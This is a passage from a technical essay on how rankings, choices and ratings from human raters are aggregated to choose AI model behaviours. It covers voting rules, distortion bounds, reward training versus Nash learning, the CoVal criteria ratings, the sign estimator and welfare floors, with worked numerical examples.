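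In all three cases, every mixture of A and B gives the raters the same total utility. The preference for alternating comes entirely from the extra volume that C adds to the space, and rewording C strengthens that preference. A developer could merge wordings that raters regard as equivalent before calculating volumes, or weight each kind of behaviour by how often existing assistants produce it. Either choice could change which policy wins.

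## What is lost when utilities are not equiprobable

Suppose a hundred raters rank two behaviours, X and Y, and nobody leaves a blank. Sixty value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, and forty value X at 0 and Y at 0.9. The developer sees only that sixty put X first and forty put Y first. Under the equiprobable-utility assumption, the first of two options is worth 0.667 on average and the second 0.333, which gives these results:

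| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value to X's 60 supporters | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Value to Y's 40 supporters | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average estimated from the rankings | **0.533** | 0.467 |
| True average | 0.36 | **0.66** |

The rankings pick X, which gives the raters little more than half the utility of Y.

X loses in the example because strength of preference depends on which side a rater is on, with all of X's supporters caring a little and all of Y's caring a lot. The utilities also aren't uniformly distributed, but that alone wouldn't cause the error. If 60% of the raters on each side had a gap of 0.1 between the options and 40% had a gap of 0.9, the average gap would be 0.42 on both sides, and X would have the higher true average by 0.084.

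The harm is also skewed. If the developer picks X instead of Y, the median rater gains 0.1, but raters lose 0.3 on average. This can easily happen with AI behaviours. For example, a joke about a disease may mildly amuse most users but badly upset the few who have it.

Finally, the two sides have *different scales*. Y's supporters place the options 0.9 apart, while X's supporters place them only 0.1 apart. If the developer stretched every rater's values to run from 0 to 1, X would average 0.6 and Y 0.4. Y is better only if the difference in spread is real rather than a difference in how people use numbers.

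With two options, the majority's choice is wrong if the minority's average utility gap is larger than the majority's by a factor greater than the ratio of majority to minority raters. That ratio is 1.5 for a 60 to 40 split and 9 for a 90 to 10 split. With longer lists, a smaller difference in how strongly raters care can change the winner. On the hundred ballots in the earlier example, B beats A 170 to 160 under the averaged rule, but A wins if the forty raters who named only A care 13% more strongly than everyone else.

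### When large numbers of raters help

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, gives conditions under which a scoring rule comes close to the highest possible total utility. He places no restriction on the rankings, so they can be as lopsided as those of real raters. He makes three assumptions about the utilities behind them:

- Each rater's utilities are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, sorted to match her ranking.
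- Each rater also has a personal intensity that multiplies her utilities. Intensities have the same average for everyone, and their variance is limited.
- All these draws are independent across raters and unrelated to the rankings.

The rule scores each place in a ranking by its expected utility. As the number of raters grows, the probability that the winner's average utility is more than any fixed amount below the best shrinks to zero, because the errors about individual raters average out. This result therefore concerns the actual total, unlike the earlier argument for Borda, which concerned expected totals.

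The developer still has to know the shape of the distribution to set the points. With seven options and normally distributed utilities, for example, second place should be 56% of the way from the middle place to the first, compared with 67% under Borda.

The two-option example violates the third condition because raters who prefer Y have systematically stronger preferences. Adding raters doesn't help, since any scoring rule that rewards first places still picks X even with a million raters in the same proportions.

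Pivato also describes a kind of polarisation that his first model can't represent. For example, one rater likes 10% of the options and detests the rest, while another is fairly happy with 60%. If the utilities of liked and disliked options come from different distributions, *approval voting* approaches the highest total utility. In approval voting, each rater marks the options she finds good enough, and the option with the most marks wins. This supports collecting marks like the "unacceptable" ones in OpenAI's survey, as long as the marks stand for about the same strength of feeling for raters on every side.

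Majority votes can also find the option with the highest total utility. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, considers the difference in utility between two options for each rater. The majority picks the option with the higher total utility exactly when the mean and the median of these differences have the same sign. If that is true of every pair, the option with the highest total utility beats all the others head to head.

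In the example, the median difference between X and Y is +0.1 and the mean difference is −0.3, so the condition fails. The condition always holds when the mean difference is larger in magnitude than the standard deviation, which is 0.49 here.

Pivato proves that the condition almost always holds in a large population if voters' utility functions are drawn independently from one multivariate normal distribution and the options have different average utilities. In his example with seven options and 10,000 voters, the probability is at least 97.5%. With the same constants but 1,000 voters, the guaranteed minimum would be only about 75%. But a normal distribution is symmetric, so it excludes the skewed harm that causes the problem in the earlier example.

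### Correlated strengths and strategic votes

Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated elections in which preference strength does depend on a voter's ranking. Each election had three candidates and 201 voters, and all six rankings were equally likely. Voters who ranked candidate x second tended to like x almost as much as their favourite, while those who ranked y second tended to like y little more than their last choice.

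These strengths make x likely to have the highest total utility. Honest rankings can't show this, because changing the value of a voter's middle candidate doesn't change her ranking.

Strategic ballots can reveal some of the lost information. A voter who places little value on her second choice may rank it last to help her favourite, while one who likes her second choice and expects her favourite to lose may rank the second choice first. Both decisions depend on how much she values the middle candidate, so x gains more strategic votes than it loses. In the simulations, voters based these decisions on noisy information about the candidates' likely scores.

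Lehtinen measured how often the candidate with the highest total utility won. In nearly every setting, that candidate won more often under strategic voting than under honest voting, and the improvement was greatest when strengths were strongly correlated with rankings. The exceptions were settings with little correlation where voters acted on the slightest expected gain, which led about 60% of them to vote strategically. In the settings he considers most realistic, 10–12% of voters voted strategically.

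Strategic voting improved the results at any level of correlation when voters could only move their second choice up, but only under strong correlation when they could only move it down. It did harm by another standard, because the winner was less often a candidate who beat every other head to head.

A developer can't count on this correction. Lehtinen's voters ranked every candidate and had some idea of who might win, while survey raters usually know nothing about the other ballots. With only two options, raters have no middle option to move up or down in their rankings, so supporters of both X and Y do best by voting honestly, and X still wins.

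### Distortion

A method's *distortion* measures how bad such errors can get. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the method selects. In the example, the ratio is 0.66/0.36, or about 1.8, so any method that picks X from those rankings has at least that much distortion.

Without limits on the utilities, the ratio could be infinite, since X's supporters might value both options at almost nothing. Boutilier and colleagues therefore assume, in their worst-case analysis, that each rater's utilities add up to 1. X does worst if its sixty supporters are indifferent, giving each option 0.5, and Y's forty supporters give Y everything. X then averages 0.3 and Y 0.7, a ratio of 2.3. Picking Y could be even worse, with a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A lottery that picks X 57% of the time and Y 43% keeps the ratio below 1.5 whatever the utilities are.

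The worst case grows quickly with list length for methods that always pick one option. Suppose half the raters put A first, half put B first, and the method picks A. If A's supporters value all m options equally and B's supporters value only B, the ratio is m + 1. Lotteries can do much better. Boutilier and colleagues prove that for some sets of rankings every lottery has a worst-case ratio of at least √m/3, and that some lottery keeps the worst-case ratio to at most √m times a very slowly growing factor.

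They also give a simpler lottery with a slightly weaker guarantee. Half the time it picks an option uniformly at random. The other half, it picks an option with probability proportional to its *harmonic score*. Each rater adds 1/j points to the score of the option they rank in place j. That option can't be worth more than 1/j to the rater, because the j − 1 options above it are worth at least as much and the rater's utilities total 1. The harmonic score is therefore an upper limit on an option's total utility. The resulting distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

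For 64 policies this limit is about 36, compared with 64 for picking a policy entirely at random. On lists of fewer than 15 options, random choice has the better guarantee. These formulas show how the loss grows on long lists but are of little use for a list of four answers. For a given set of ballots, a developer can instead use linear programming to compute the lottery with the lowest worst-case ratio.

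### Worst cases on truncated ballots

Truncated rankings raise the worst-case distortion because a popular option may not appear on any ballot. Suppose raters name one answer out of four, and half name A and half name B. Every rater might assign 0.5 to the answer she named and 0.5 to C. C then averages 0.5, A and B average 0.25, and D averages 0. But the ballots would be the same if D and C swapped places. No lottery over the answers can guarantee an average above 0.25 in both cases, so the distortion is at least 2.

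The same construction works when raters rank only their top k of m options. Suppose the ballots mention half the options, each equally often, and every rater values the same unmentioned option as highly as each of the k options she ranked. The ratio is then at least m/(2k).

The harmonic argument also gives an upper limit. An unranked option can be worth at most 1/(k + 1) to a rater, because the k options she ranked are worth at least as much. With H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, a lottery like the one above has a distortion of at most 2√(mH) + 2m/(k + 1). For 64 policies the limits are:

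| Places each rater fills | No method can guarantee less than | Some lottery guarantees at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 62 |
| 4 | 8 | 49 |
| 8 | 4 | 41 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 37 |
| 64 | 2.7 | 36 |

The true worst case lies between the two columns. Each doubling of k halves the lower limit until k is somewhat above √m, and after that even complete rankings can't improve the guarantee much. Asking raters to fill eight or sixteen of 64 places can therefore give nearly as good a guarantee as asking them to fill all 64. This assumes that utilities sum to 1 and that every rater fills the same number of places.

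### Reward training and Nash learning

Partly random choices can reveal how strongly people feel. A rater who slightly prefers X will sometimes choose Y, while one who strongly prefers Y will hardly ever choose X. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to analyse methods for training language models. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model. A rater whose utilities for two responses differ by g chooses the one she values more with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where β sets how consistent the choices are.

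Applied to the two-option example, the model gives:

| β | Share of choices for X | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 38% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 44% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 53% | 10.0 |

Counting choices gives the right answer, Y, until β reaches about 16, because raters who weakly prefer X often choose Y. Above that value, these raters choose X so reliably that their weak preference looks like a strong one.

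The last column comes from a formula that Gölz and colleagues prove for any method with one comparison per rater, however many raters there are:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Choice probabilities level off as utility differences grow, because a rater who is already certain of her choice can't show that she cares more. If the probabilities rose linearly with utility differences, averaging the choices would give the average utilities exactly. Because they don't, some distortion is unavoidable even with unlimited data. The same limit applies to a broad class of methods, including Borda and maximal lotteries, even when each rater makes several comparisons.

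The next table summarises the results for particular methods. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy that no other policy can beat on average in the raters' comparisons. Without other restrictions, this policy amounts to a maximal lottery.

| Method | No limit on changes to the model | Limited changes to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Grows exponentially with β, or has no upper limit |
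| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The right-hand column describes normal practice, in which developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting behaviour. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within that limit. The distortion of reward-based training can be arbitrarily large if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee regardless of the starting model, the limit on changes or how pairs are chosen.

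Unlike the bounds for rankings without randomness, none of these bounds grows with the number of options. That improvement depends on the assumption that inconsistency reflects weak preference. A careful rater may choose X every time for a small but clear reason, and her choices then look the same as those of someone who cares a great deal. Nash learning also fails in the two-option example because, with only two options and no other restriction, it picks the one with more than half the choices, as reward-based training does.

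### Why typical losses may be smaller

The worst case assumes the least favourable utilities that fit the rankings. In the calculation above, all of X's supporters were indifferent and all of Y's supporters cared as much as possible. Besides the worst case, Boutilier and colleagues tested scoring rules on simulated utilities and a real dataset. Several rules, including Borda, had very low distortion on average.

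Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, report a similar contrast between the worst case and real data. They prove that *random dictatorship*, in which a randomly drawn participant decides, has a worst-case ratio with no upper limit. The loss is greatest when a small group feels strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. This pattern didn't generally arise in the four datasets they used, which cover people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare.

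The result is encouraging, but the researchers had to infer each participant's utilities from their choices with a Bradley–Terry model. The size of these utilities reflects how consistently someone chooses, so they may miss strong feelings that don't show up as consistency. Developers also tend to survey people about contested questions, where one side is more likely to have much more at stake than the other.

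### CoVal's ratings

One remedy is to ask raters how much they care. In the CoVal study, Hitzig and colleagues used ratings of criteria instead of ratings of whole responses. For each prompt, the original raters gave a score from −10 to 10 to each of six criteria that a response might meet, such as presenting arguments on both sides. The sign showed whether the response should meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size showed how much the rater cared. Raters could also add their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

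After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each. A response's score on the full list is

the sum, over the criteria it meets, of (mean rating) × (number of raters)^(1/4),

divided by the highest achievable score. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and scores a response by the share it meets.

The score multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but far less than adding up their ratings would. A criterion that sixteen people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10. Adding up the ratings would give 80 and 10.

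To test these scores, 982 people ranked three responses to each prompt. They were 685 of the original raters and 297 new participants from 31 countries. One response was the original raters' top-ranked response, and the others were rewrites, one to meet more of the criteria and one for general helpfulness and clarity.

When two responses had different scores and were not tied in a rater's ranking, the rater preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar for both versions of the score and for both old and new participants. No score can get close to 100% on this test if people disagree. For example, if 70% of raters prefer one response, a score that correctly predicts the majority's choice is right for only 70% of raters.

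The scores were better at predicting the group's order by average position. The full list agreed with that order on 75% of pairs and CoVal-core on 76%, or about 2.3 of the three pairs per prompt. Raters were also more likely to prefer the higher-scoring response when the difference in score was larger.

These results show that the criteria can predict rankings, including those of people who didn't help write the criteria, but not that the scores measure utility. The group's order is the Borda order, which puts X above Y in the two-option example, so a score that correctly favoured Y would fail the test. Larger score gaps went with wider agreement, but not necessarily with stronger feeling.

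The choice of responses may also have helped the scores, because one rewrite was designed to meet the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the participants and synthetic prompts don't support strong claims about people in general, and that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views in the group. Testing whether the scores measure utility would require data on how strongly raters prefer one response to another, such as how much they would give up to get it, which rankings don't provide.

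### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) tries to recover average utility without asking for ratings. It first explains why standard reward training gets this average wrong. If the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, the fitted reward is a weighted average of the raters' utilities, and raters whose choices are less predictable get more weight. The weight depends on the variance of a rater's choices, p(1 − p), where p is the rater's chance of choosing one response. The variance is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and 0.0475 for someone who is 95% certain.

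Their *sign estimator* replaces the loss with one that counts only whether the fitted scores put the preferred response first, regardless of how far apart the scores are. It assumes symmetry, meaning that raters' utilities are equally likely to lie a given distance above or below the population's average. For each pair, most raters then prefer the response with the higher average utility, as they do under Pivato's condition on means and medians. Scores that agree with as many choices as possible therefore put the responses in order of average utility.

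The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, whose profiles came from real people's answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o mini estimated each simulated person's chance of preferring one response to another for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a set of feature weights to each person and treated the average of these weights as the truth. Standard training produced weights that pointed 63° away from this average, and the sign estimator reduced the angle to 41°. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption.

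This is a substantial improvement for a small change in training. But the raters were simulated, and the researchers derived the raters' true utilities from choice probabilities, so the test assumes that more consistent choices indicate stronger preferences.

The sign estimator also can't solve the problem that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce it. In one version, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 4, so the average effect is −0.5. Under their choice model, people still choose the option about 52% of the time. Standard training and the sign estimator both give it a positive score, because both follow the majority when there are only two options.

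### Limits on harm

A developer who has estimated each rater's utilities can also calculate how much each person gains or loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each response by its features and each person by a weight for every feature. A system's *impact* is the average amount of each feature that its choices add, compared with choosing between two responses at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. Total welfare is also a weighted sum of these amounts, so the developer can maximise it while requiring that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen floor.

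In the two-option example, always giving Y raises average utility by 0.15 compared with a coin toss. Y's supporters gain 0.45 each, and X's supporters lose 0.05 each. If nobody may lose more than 0.02, the system has to give X at least 30% of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.06. If nobody may lose anything, only the coin toss is allowed. A floor can protect a large group from a trivial loss by denying a smaller group a much larger gain, so the developer needs to choose it carefully.

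The researchers applied such floors to 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot responses. Maximising total welfare, reward-based training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random choices would have. The floors removed the harm beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people's floors were hard to meet. The floors' guarantees depend on features that capture what people care about. They are also subject to the uncertainty about whether different people's estimated utilities have the same unit.

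### Whether ratings are comparable

Suppose the hundred raters score X and Y directly from −10 to 10, and everyone converts utility into ratings in the same way, so that a utility of 0 becomes −10 and a utility of 1 becomes 10. X's supporters rate X at 2 and Y at 0, and Y's supporters rate X at −10 and Y at 8. X averages −2.8 and Y averages 3.2, so Y, the better option, wins. But if X's supporters exaggerate their 2-point gap to more than 12 points, and Y's supporters don't change their ratings, X wins.

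Random differences in how people use the scale matter much less. Pivato treats ratings as true utilities plus random errors, with an unknown conversion factor for each person. If the errors average zero and a point on the scale is worth the same on average for every rater, the option with the highest average rating comes close to the highest total utility in a large population. In his example, 600,000 raters are enough to keep the shortfall within 1.1% of the utility range with 99% probability. With 1,000 raters, the same formula only guarantees a shortfall within 12% of the range with 95% probability, though this bound is conservative and the usual shortfall should be much smaller.

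Averaging over more raters doesn't remove the bias that arises if X's supporters mostly come from a country where people use the ends of a scale freely and Y's supporters from one where people stay near the middle. A developer could stretch each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, so that nobody gains influence by using a wider range. With two options, however, this makes every preference count as a full point, and X wins again. With more options, raters who want to influence the result do best to give each option either 0 or 1, which turns the ratings into approval votes.

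Lehtinen argues that limits on people's scales also express an ethical judgement. In his example, one voter values x at 2 and y at 0.5, while two others value x at 0 and y at 0.5. Option x has the higher total, 2 against 1.5, but many people would choose y because x gives two voters their worst outcome. He concludes that voters' scales may differ, since some people care more than others, but not so much that one person counts ten times as much as another.

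A developer can at least check whether the two sides use the scale differently by including a few outcomes in the survey that should matter about equally to everyone, such as the assistant being unavailable for an hour or giving a wrong train time. If X's supporters rate these as far more serious than Y's supporters do, they probably exaggerate their other ratings too, and the developer can adjust for it. This adjustment is reliable only if these outcomes are about equally bad for both groups.
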